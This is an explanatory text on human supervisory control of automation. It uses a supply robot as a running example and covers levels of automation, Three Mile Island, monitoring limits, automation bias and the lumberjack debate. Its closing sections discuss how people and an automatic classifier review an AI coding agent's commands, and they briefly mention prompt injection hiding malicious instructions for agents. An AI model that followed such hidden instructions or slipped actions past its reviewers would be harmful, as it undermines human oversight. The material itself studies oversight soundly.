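Once the supply robot drives itself, its supervisor has to know whether the run is going to plan, but she no longer has to see the track to keep the robot on it. She follows the run mainly through numbers, symbols and alerts that a computer selects for her.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared that computer to a knowledgeable staff member who stands between the operator and the process. They also recognised a looser form of supervisory control, in which the computer only processes data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed actions.

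### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, list in the order in which they usually occur. For the supply robot, they might look like this:

1. **Plan.** The supervisor chooses the route, the load and the time of departure.
2. **Teach.** She puts the plan into a form the computer can use, by storing the route and setting the motor current at which the robot must stop.
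3. **Monitor.** She watches the robot's position, speed and battery charge.
4. **Intervene.** When the robot stops at a fallen branch, she sends it around, steers it by hand or calls it back.
5. **Learn.** She notices that the ford is harder to cross after rain and changes the plan for the next wet day.

Poor planning and teaching make more work for the operator later. If she sets the motor current limit too low, the robot stops on every hill and she spends the run answering alerts. If she sets it too high, the robot may dig itself into the mud before it alerts her.

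### Ten levels and four stages

The scale of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 review has ten levels. Chen and colleagues give a version adapted from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The last column applies it to the branch on the track:

| Level | What the computer does | At the fallen branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The supervisor decides what to do and steers the robot herself |
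| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists driving over, passing left, passing right, waiting and turning back |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists passing left and turning back |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests passing left |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if she approves | The robot passes left after she presses a button |
| 6 | Gives her a limited time to veto | The robot passes left after ten seconds unless she stops it |
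| 7 | Acts, then informs her as necessary | The robot passes left and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her only if she asks | The robot passes left and she can look up the detour |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her only if it "decides" to | A message appears only if the detour meets a condition in the program |
| 10 | Makes all decisions and ignores her | The robot passes left, and she can neither overrule it nor find out |

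The robot makes the same detour at every level from 7 to 10, and only the supervisor's knowledge and power to object change. A designer who moves the robot from level 7 to level 9 might therefore see no difference in a test on the track, although the supervisor would know less about the detour.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The supply robot collects its readings and drives without help, does a little analysis when it compares the motor current with a limit, and leaves the choice at the branch to its supervisor. Another robot might identify the branch and recommend a detour, but need a person to steer. Calling both robots "half automated" would hide this difference. The ten levels best describe the choice of an action,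 since a veto with a time limit has no obvious meaning when a sensor is taking a temperature.

### The SUPERMAN experiments

Brooks and Sheridan compared SUPERMAN, a supervisory control system, with four ways of manually controlling a remote arm: switches, a joystick, and a master-slave arm with or without force feedback. Operators performed several tasks using one or two camera views, always with a clear picture and no delay.

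| Task | The operator's part under supervisory control | Time under supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool from a rack, and returning it | Press a button | Shorter than with every manual method except the master-slave arm with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Place the gripper on the nut and start the program | The same |
| Opening or closing a valve | Place the gripper on the valve and start the program | Shorter than with every manual method when there was one view; with two views, shorter only than with the more complex methods |
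| Sorting 13 blocks into two buckets by size | Grasp each block and press the button for its bucket | Longer than with either master-slave arm, shorter than with the joystick or switches |
| Digging plastic beads that stood in for the sea floor | Position the shovel and start the program | The same as for sorting |

The pattern depends on how much the operator still had to do by hand. Each supervised task took

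total time = time to show the computer where to start + time for the computer to finish

The computer's time was nearly constant, but the operator's time grew as the manual controls became clumsier. Fetching a tool needed no manual positioning because the rack was always in the same place. A nut could be anywhere, so the operator first had to find it on the screen and line up the gripper, which involved all the difficulties of remote perception. Supervisory control helped most with fetching tools, and it helped untrained people more than trained ones.

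Supervisory control also generally reduced errors such as collisions, but it introduced a new one. Brooks and Sheridan report in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that operators occasionally pressed the wrong button and sent a block to the wrong bucket. An operator who moves an arm by hand can see it heading the wrong way and correct it, whereas one wrong button press makes the system accurately carry out an entire movement to the wrong place.

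The experiments consisted of 680 runs, but only three people did most of the tasks, and only one did the valve and digging tasks. The most experienced participant was Brooks, who had built the system. The researchers ran no significance tests, and they calculated the supervised times for the nut and the valve from the formula instead of timing complete runs. The large differences between supervisory control and the switches are therefore more convincing than the small ones between supervisory control and the best master-slave arm.

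Brooks and Sheridan saw no theoretical reason for a master-slave arm to be faster than a computer-controlled one, since a computer could copy a person's best movement. In practice, the computer needed time to calculate and moved the arm rigidly, while people adapted and combined their movements. Brooks and Sheridan also noticed, though they had not planned to study it, that people complained of fatigue and boredom during manual work and needed rests between runs, but did the supervised runs back to back without such complaints.

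### What a message can mean

SUPERMAN's program for opening a valve, like its program for unscrewing a nut, worked in half-turns. When the resistance rose above a set value, the program treated the valve as fully open, released it and displayed "VALVE OPEN". A valve jammed halfway would also have resisted and produced the same message.

The program for screwing in a bolt made two checks. Too much resistance during the first turn meant that the threads had crossed. The arm then pulled back gently, and if the bolt came away, the threads had not caught. The second check allowed the program to distinguish between threads that had crossed, threads that had not caught, and threads that had caught, which made its report to the operator less ambiguous.

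Designers make similar choices for every display that a supervisor uses. They decide which variables to measure, which to show, how to combine them, and how far each can go before an alarm sounds. A green "run normal" symbol for the supply robot might mean that its speed, current, charge and position are all within limits. If the water containers fell off, the symbol would stay green unless the designer had included the load's weight among those variables.

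The absence of an alarm is even more ambiguous. All may be well, there may be a fault that no sensor measures, or the link may have failed. A regular signal confirming that the link works rules out only the last possibility.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of a misleading indicator comes from the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened automatically. Within seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, so the control system cut the power that held it open, and a lamp on the control panel went out. But the valve had stuck open, and cooling water continued to escape.

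The lamp followed the electrical command to the valve. It had no connection to anything that measured the valve's position:

| Command | Valve | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | On |
| Close | Closed | Off |
| Close | Stuck open | Off |

The operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve was closed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The lamp could show whether the control system had sent the command, but not whether the valve had stuck open again.

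Other readings pointed to the leak. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had leaked slightly for some time, so the operators were used to a high temperature there. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. No instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators saw the level rising in another vessel and became convinced that the system held too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply. About two hours and twenty minutes passed before someone closed a second valve in the same line. About half of the reactor core eventually melted.

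American regulators afterwards required plants to indicate the actual position of such valves. The same distinction applies to the supply robot. A "brake on" symbol may mean that the supervisor has sent the command, that the robot has received it, or that a sensor has detected the brake gripping the wheel, and only the sensor reading is evidence that the robot will stay on the slope.

### Signals, signs and symbols

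In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described three ways an operator can use the same reading. She can use it as a signal, a quantity she follows continuously, as when she adjusts a control to keep a needle on a mark. She can use it as a sign, which calls for a familiar action, such as stopping the robot if the current stays above the limit for ten seconds. Or she can use it as a symbol, something to reason with, as when she sees that the current has risen and the speed has dropped on flat ground, and infers that something is dragging on the wheels.

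Rasmussen linked these uses to three kinds of behaviour, based on skill, rules and knowledge. Signs make routine work quick, but they are reliable only in situations like those in which the operator learned them. At Three Mile Island, the operators took the dark lamp as a sign that the valve was closed. To discover the leak, they had to use the hot pipe, the falling pressure and the lamp as symbols, and ask what state of the plant could produce all three. They had to do this amid alarms that required immediate action.

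Supervisors usually get few signals like those a driver gets from the road, because the computer handles continuous control. They work mostly with signs until something unfamiliar happens, and then they have to reason from symbols.

### The pulp-mill operators

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff observed this change in American pulp mills. In her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she described how the mills moved operators away from the machinery and into control rooms with computer screens. The operators were used to telling how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire, and judging pulp by its feel and smell. In the control room they had numbers, and some found it hard to believe that the numbers described anything real.

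Zuboff argued that operators now needed "intellective" skills, meaning the ability to build a picture of the process by reasoning explicitly from data. She saw gains as well as losses in the change, because the data also covered things that nobody on the floor could see or smell, such as slow trends and the relations between distant parts of a mill.

Her evidence came from interviews and observation, so it does not establish how many faults the operators missed after the change or whether they ran the mills better. It does describe people who had known the process directly before they knew it through a screen, and who could connect a number with the pulp they had once held. Likewise, a supervisor who has driven the pickup along the farm track can connect a rise in current at 900 metres with the ford. Someone who has only seen the map has to learn that connection from the data or from a colleague.

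### Displays that show physical constraints

A display can spare operators some of this reasoning by showing the relationships that must hold among the variables. Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed this approach around 1990 and called it ecological interface design.

A water tank is a simple case. Water cannot appear or vanish, so:

rate of change of contents = inflow − outflow

On a conventional panel, the operator reads inflow, outflow and level from three separate gauges and subtracts outflow from inflow. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar along the top of the tank and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, with a line joining their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. If the line is vertical but the level is falling, water is escaping somewhere or an instrument is wrong. The operator can see the contradiction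 without having met that fault before.

At Three Mile Island, the relevant constraint was the boiling point of water, which rises with pressure. Water boils at about 340°C at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which is close to the reactor's normal level, but at about 285°C at 70 times atmospheric pressure. At 300°C, it therefore stays liquid at the higher pressure and turns to steam at the lower one. A graph of temperature against pressure, with the boiling curve drawn on it, would have shown the reactor's state as a single point moving across the curve.

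In laboratory experiments with a simulated pair of reservoirs, Vicente and his colleagues found that such displays helped people diagnose faults. The display still depends on its sensors, and a designer can draw only the constraints she knows. For the supply robot, a bar along the route could show how far the remaining charge will carry it, and would end before the wood if the charge was too low. The bar would not reveal a branch that fell an hour ago, because no physical law relates the branch to the battery charge.

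An automated system's planned actions can also matter to its supervisor as much as the physics. Chen and colleagues' review includes an ecological display from 2004 that drew the automation's planned course as dotted lines. If the map showed the supply robot's next planned movement, the supervisor could object before the robot made it.

### How many gauges one person can watch

An operator can look closely at only one part of a display at a time, however good the display is. In the 1960s, the engineering psychologist John Senders used a theorem from communications engineering to estimate how often the operator has to look at each part. To follow a varying quantity, an observer has to sample it at least twice per cycle of its fastest variation.

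Suppose that a reading rises and falls at up to 0.05 hertz, or one cycle every 20 seconds. It needs a look every 10 seconds. If each look takes 0.8 seconds, including the movement of the eyes, then twelve such gauges take:

12 × 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.96

The supervisor spends 96% of her time looking at gauges, which leaves 0.4 seconds in every 10 to think, speak or act. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she could watch at most eight gauges (64%), since a ninth would bring her to 72%.

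The calculation assumes that the gauges are unrelated, that the operator spaces her looks evenly and that she has to follow every rise and fall. Often, though, she only needs to know whether a value will cross a limit, so she can safely ignore a battery at 90% for several minutes. In Senders's experiments, people did look more often at dials that changed faster, but they tended to check slow dials more often than necessary and fast ones less often than necessary.

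An alarm can reduce the number of looks, but only for the conditions that its designer foresaw.

### How many robots one person can supervise

The same reasoning applies to robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep working:

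fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If the supply robot moves at 2 metres per second and every 120 metres meets a problem it cannot handle, its neglect time is 60 seconds. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to solve each problem, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. After attending to one robot, she has 60 seconds before it needs her again, which is just enough time to attend to four others. With a sixth robot, a full round would take 90 seconds, and each robot would stand idle for 15 of them.

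This schedule works only if the robots need help in turn. Real robots often get stuck at about the same time, and one has to wait while the operator deals with another. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction involves 15 seconds of queueing, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3. The formula gives a robot's waiting time the same weight as the operator's own time, although she is busy with another robot while it waits. This is reasonable for an aircraft that may be flying into danger, but it may be too strict for a supply robot that can safely stand on a track. The owner of such robots might prefer six that are sometimes idle to three that rarely are.

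Both formulas assume that the robots are identical and do independent tasks. Cummings and Mitchell present even the stricter result only as an upper limit. The first formula also leaves the operator no spare time, since five robots keep her busy for 75 seconds out of every 75. Even if the robots never queued, the 70% guideline would limit her to three, which would keep her busy 60% of the time.

A robot may also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help, and faster controls would do little to shorten that wait. Cummings and Mitchell studied this problem with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their planned routes, while the operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because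 of lost situation awareness rather than queueing. The predicted capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated version, where the operator had to step in only for exceptions.

Neglect time can mislead designers too. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the work doesn't get done any sooner. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run alone for longer, but writing them may take the operator so long that she saves no time. Neglect time also depends on trust, since an operator who distrusts a robot will step in before she has to.

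Interaction time is harder to measure because much of it is thought. An operator looking at one robot's picture may be planning for another. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoided this problem by measuring how many robots people kept active and how long each stayed active, then calculating the interaction effort from the formula.

*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Fong, Kaber and colleagues) divides the response time for a single incident into four parts: delivering the robot's request, noticing it, understanding the situation and planning, and carrying out the plan. If the supply robot stands at the branch for 40 seconds, its owner needs to know which part took longest. A louder alert might speed up noticing but not planning, which could require a better picture of the branch.

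### Where people look when they monitor two robots

Two studies from 2026 examined screens that show several robots. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched two household robots for eight minutes. Each robot had three camera views, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper, so six videos played at once. The robots tidied a kitchen, worked in a living room or searched a hallway for a missing person.

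People did not divide their attention evenly. They concentrated on a few of the six views, and different people favoured different ones. To find out what drew them from one robot to the other, Zhou and colleagues calculated a score for each kind of behaviour:

attraction = share of gaze shifts towards the behaviour ÷ share of time it occupied

A behaviour that took up 10% of the session and attracted 20% of the shifts would score 2. Fine arm and gripper movements scored above 1, as did actions with a clear goal. Driving from place to place and standing idle scored below 1. People who watched the same setting agreed fairly well on which actions attracted them, but agreement across the three settings was weak.

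Senders's rule would predict something similar, since a working gripper changes faster than a parked robot. But a supervisor most needs to notice a robot that has stopped when it should be moving, and a stopped robot attracts little attention. One participant reported becoming bored when a robot got stuck and becoming attentive again only when it seemed to discover a new object. A display could mark any robot that has made no progress for a set time.

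The participants watched recordings and could not intervene, so the study measured interest more than supervision. They also had to talk to the robots to stay alert, which may have changed where they looked. Each participant saw a different pair of videos, and the researchers had no standard for where a good supervisor should have looked.

### Sharing a display between operators

When one person cannot watch every robot, several people can divide the work, but then each has to know what the others' robots are doing. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, tested eight pairs of people in a simulated nuclear power plant. One person flew a drone with a radiation sensor and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find a radiation source, shut it off with a valve,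 and bring a rescue dummy to safety. Every pair worked in three arrangements:

| | Same room, shared display | Separate rooms, shared display | Same room, individual displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions per run | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Delay in handing over between operators | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
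| Words spoken per run | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 58 | 42 |

Endsley's freeze method measured how much the partners knew about the situation. Partners with individual displays had to describe to each other what a shared display would have let them both see. They talked almost twice as much as partners with a shared display but knew less about the situation. Separating the partners raised their workload sharply, but giving them individual displays in the same room did not raise it significantly.

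But the shared display also included three fixed cameras that covered the main locations in the plant, while the individual displays showed only the operator's own robot camera. Some of the improvement may have come from these extra views rather than from sharing. The operators also steered their robots continuously, so the results apply only partly to supervisors. A supervisor looks at each robot less often than a driver does, and may benefit more from a colleague who notices that one has stopped.

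## How automation changes the supervisor's attention, memory and judgement

A supervisor with a good display and only one robot to watch can still fail when she has to intervene. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants. She observed that a designer who considers operators unreliable will try to remove them, but will still leave them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. People learn to do both by running the process themselves, which the automation now does.

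### What an operator loses by not doing the work

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and makes the process swing around it. Without practice, the experienced operator may become a beginner again. If she takes over and the process starts to swing, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged a correction. She also usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

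A supervisor who takes over from automation starts without the running knowledge that manual control would have given her. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than a list of readings. Similarly, an operator who has driven a supply robot for the last kilometre knows that its left wheels slipped in every puddle and has already decided to take the ford slowly, while one who takes over at the ford has only the readings for speed and battery charge.

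Long-term knowledge fades too, because people forget what they do not use and understand little of what they learned only in a classroom. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on these operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge called it impossible for a person to monitor an automated system effectively, because vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not reliably solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can,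 using more factors, nobody can check those decisions as they are made, and the supervisor can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose mud is building up around the supply robot's axle, and the computer raises the motor current to hold the speed at 2 metres per second. If the current starts at 20 amperes, rises by 2 amperes a minute and cannot exceed 40, the speed stays normal for ten minutes and then drops. A driver working the throttle by hand would have noticed herself pushing it further and further forward. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual changes in the process and to fail obviously.

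### Taking over late

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over a task that a machine has been doing. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness fell most likely because people had gone from actively working through the decisions to passively receiving them.

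Their finding supports Bainbridge's argument about running knowledge and shows why a fast handover of the controls is not enough. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds to work out what is happening, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 metres along the track before she makes her first correction.

### Missing a failure

Researchers call insufficient checking of an automated function "complacency". Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected system malfunctions, and they had to detect any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low or stayed high in some conditions, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others.

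When people had other tasks besides monitoring an automated routine, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at detecting its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. They detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

This contrast suggests a different cause from the half-hour limit on vigilance. People who only had to monitor did well, so boredom is a poor explanation. Those who also had to steer and manage fuel probably shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it more.

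Checking a gauge infrequently can be a sensible choice. If the gauge changes so slowly that a look every ten minutes is enough for normal work, a supervisor who follows that schedule will miss about half of the faults that last five minutes. An investigator who wants to call her complacent has to show how often she should have looked, and a missed fault is not enough to show that. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to complacency as an explanation is strongest when nobody has set a standard for how often to look.

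### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act because the machine gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. To study it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) first worked out which readings a person would need in order to check each piece of advice. They then had 56 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule.

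After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six ordinary faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, one group continued by hand and three groups had an automated aid. The experimenters had told the students with an aid that it was imperfect and that they should check it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

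| Group (14 people each) | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right | Wrong diagnoses of the extra fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | No aid | 1 |
| Aid gave a diagnosis | 28.3 s | 6 |
| Aid also recommended actions | 28.5 s | 7 |
| Aid also carried out the actions after approval | 20.9 s | 5 |

People with an aid diagnosed nearly all ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for people without one. But 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it when it was wrong.

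Of the 18 people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error, and seven had left some out. People who detected the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Some of them may have looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, and others may have noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid. Requiring supervisors to open every necessary reading would therefore not have prevented most of these errors.

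The three kinds of aid did not differ significantly in how many people followed the wrong diagnosis, but with 14 people per group, the experiment could detect only a large difference. The amount of support did matter in a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues. One version of an aid told pilots where ice had formed on the aircraft, and the other also recommended a response. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they did without it, and worse still if it also recommended a response.

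In two of Manzey's earlier studies with a similar task, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. These results differ too much to give a general figure for how often supervisors do so.

The last block tested whether people could still do the work without the aid. Those who had received only diagnoses or recommendations kept the oxygen level within its limits better than they had in the first block, while those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues considered this evidence weak, but it fits Bainbridge's prediction that unused manual skill deteriorates.

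### Losing track of the mode

A mode is a setting that changes what a command does. Suppose the supply robot's stop button holds it still indefinitely under manual control, but pauses it for only 30 seconds when it is following a stored route. If the supervisor wrongly believes she has manual control, she may press the button and tell a soldier to start unloading, only for the robot to drive off 30 seconds later.

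Even a supervisor who is watching closely can experience mode confusion, in which she may see the right readings but interpret them by the rules of the wrong mode. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested how well airline pilots understood the computer that manages a flight. They built events into a simulated flight to show whether pilots could track what the computer was doing and predict what it would do next. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the events revealed gaps in their understanding that could matter in an unusual situation with little time.

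A mode error may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. According to Endsley, the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a speed of 150 knots, or about 15,190 feet per minute, the intended angle would give:

descent rate = 15,190 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet per minute

The aircraft would therefore have descended almost four times as fast as the crew intended. If the display used the same format for both settings, the error would be hard to notice, however often the crew looked at the number.

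### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers combine these effects into a general rule that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that some of them published in 2014.

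The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did, and compared that order with how well people performed. Its measure was Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every increase. Tau averaged +0.51 for routine work, based on 16 of the experiments, and −0.34 for manual work after the automation had failed, based on nine. Situation awareness also fell somewhat with more automation (−0.29).

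The losses seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. The average for manual work after a failure was −0.90 for that change, but it came from only two experiments, one of which was the life-support study. The meta-analysis also used ranks, so it cannot show how large the losses were; a significant delay of two seconds would count as much as a complete failure to recover. Most of the participants were students.

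The main challenge to the expected trade-offs of automation comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found none of the expected effects on workload or on performance during failures.

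Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the plant's equipment failed, rather than the automation. A computer guided the crews through a test of the plant's pressure relief system, and during some tests a valve failed to close while the computer kept working. A system that helps people manage faults may well help more when it does more, as long as the system itself works. On the farm track, this would be like testing a navigation aid with a fallen branch instead of a wrong map.

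The situation awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings were important, rather than their current values. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had only eight crews, so it could have missed real differences, and it had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The crews' own ratings, however, suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

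Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had already given up on models based on levels of automation after four studies, which they presented in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a separate reply to the engineer David Kaber, they drew on 20 years of realistic simulator studies to argue for building knowledge from experiments in complex workplaces. *Impact of Automation*, a study by Balfe et al. of another complex control setting, partly supports them. In that study, workload fell as automation increased, during disruptions as well as normal work, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

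The objection about what failed is convincing, because the nuclear study gives no reason to think that licensed crews would cope if their computerised procedures were wrong. Even so, the meta-analysis is weak evidence that they would do as badly as students with a few hours of training. There is therefore reasonable evidence for the trade-off among newly trained people whose automation suddenly fails, but its size among experienced crews is unknown.

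Even a real trade-off would not mean that less automation is better. Let *G* be the time that extra automation saves on a routine run, *L* the additional time lost when it fails, and *p* the chance of failure on each run. The extra automation saves time on average if:

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If automation saves two minutes on a routine run of the supply robot but adds an hour when it fails, it saves time overall as long as it fails on fewer than about one run in 31. Time would be the wrong measure, though, if a failure could injure someone.

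### People supervising software agents

Supervisors now face similar problems with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Claude Code, made by the company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer. By default, it originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

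In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review of these actions the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people had been approving 97% of permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless.

According to the software vendor Hyrax, people in Anthropic's 2026 test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

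The decline resembles the one that Parasuraman and colleagues found with steadily reliable automation. But fatigue within a session cannot fully explain it, because people let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may already have had a habit of approving commands, or may not have understood what the commands would do. Reminders to stay alert would help only with the habit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier was better than manual review.

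The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Adding a human reviewer would not help much at the rates in this test. If people and the classifier missed commands independently, 0.11 × 0.864, or about 9.5%, of the dangerous commands would pass both. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails is also unanswered here.

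Hyrax reports that people rejected 39% of an agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wants, whereas a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the work so far. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they found.

As they gain experience, many people stop approving each step. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study. People who had used it for at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

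These experienced users had moved towards supervisory control, but the figures do not show that they intervened at the right moments. jc-aiwiki also reports that the agent's typical turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Turns that long would be much harder to watch continuously.

Growing trust may explain the change, but Anthropic offered another explanation in the same study, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The default settings required approval for every action, so some people who preferred to give the agent more independence may have changed them once they knew the product. People with that preference may also have been more likely to keep using the agent for hundreds of sessions.

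The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor agents. Some of the argument fits their work well. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code gets less practice and knows less about how the program works when she has to repair it, but the usage data do not measure this loss.

Findings about time pressure apply less well to the supervision of software agents. A nuclear plant or a moving robot keeps changing while the operator thinks, but a software agent can usually wait at a permission request for as long as she needs. She can also reread the commands and, in many cases, restore an earlier version of the files. Taking over slowly is therefore inconvenient rather than dangerous, unless the agent has already deleted a database or sent private data elsewhere.

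In other ways, supervising an agent is harder. Licensed control-room crews train for years on one plant, but anyone can use a software agent to write code they cannot read. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Experiments with faulty valves and mistaken diagnoses give designers little help against an attacker who is trying to make a dangerous action look routine.

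### Which remedies work

One possible remedy is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between the person and the machine during the work. Bainbridge described a 1979 version in which a computer began to make decisions when other tasks were waiting. The threshold was one waiting task if the operator was controlling the process by hand, or three if an autopilot was. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues later studied the approach for the US Navy in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*.

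Temporarily giving an automated task back to the operator can reduce complacency and help her notice failures. In a 1996 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a flight simulation. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. But a changeover takes time and attention, and it may cause mode confusion if the operator doesn't know which tasks are hers.

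Training can include failures too. In the earlier life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to follow its diagnoses without checking them properly. The benefit seems to depend on the type of failure, though. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment with 24 people. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The experience made people less likely to overlook later faults when no alarm sounded, but no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Supervisors who have practised with missed alarms therefore also need practice with wrong diagnoses.

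Operators should experience deliberate failures in training rather than in normal operation. Bainbridge warned that making a working system fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it.

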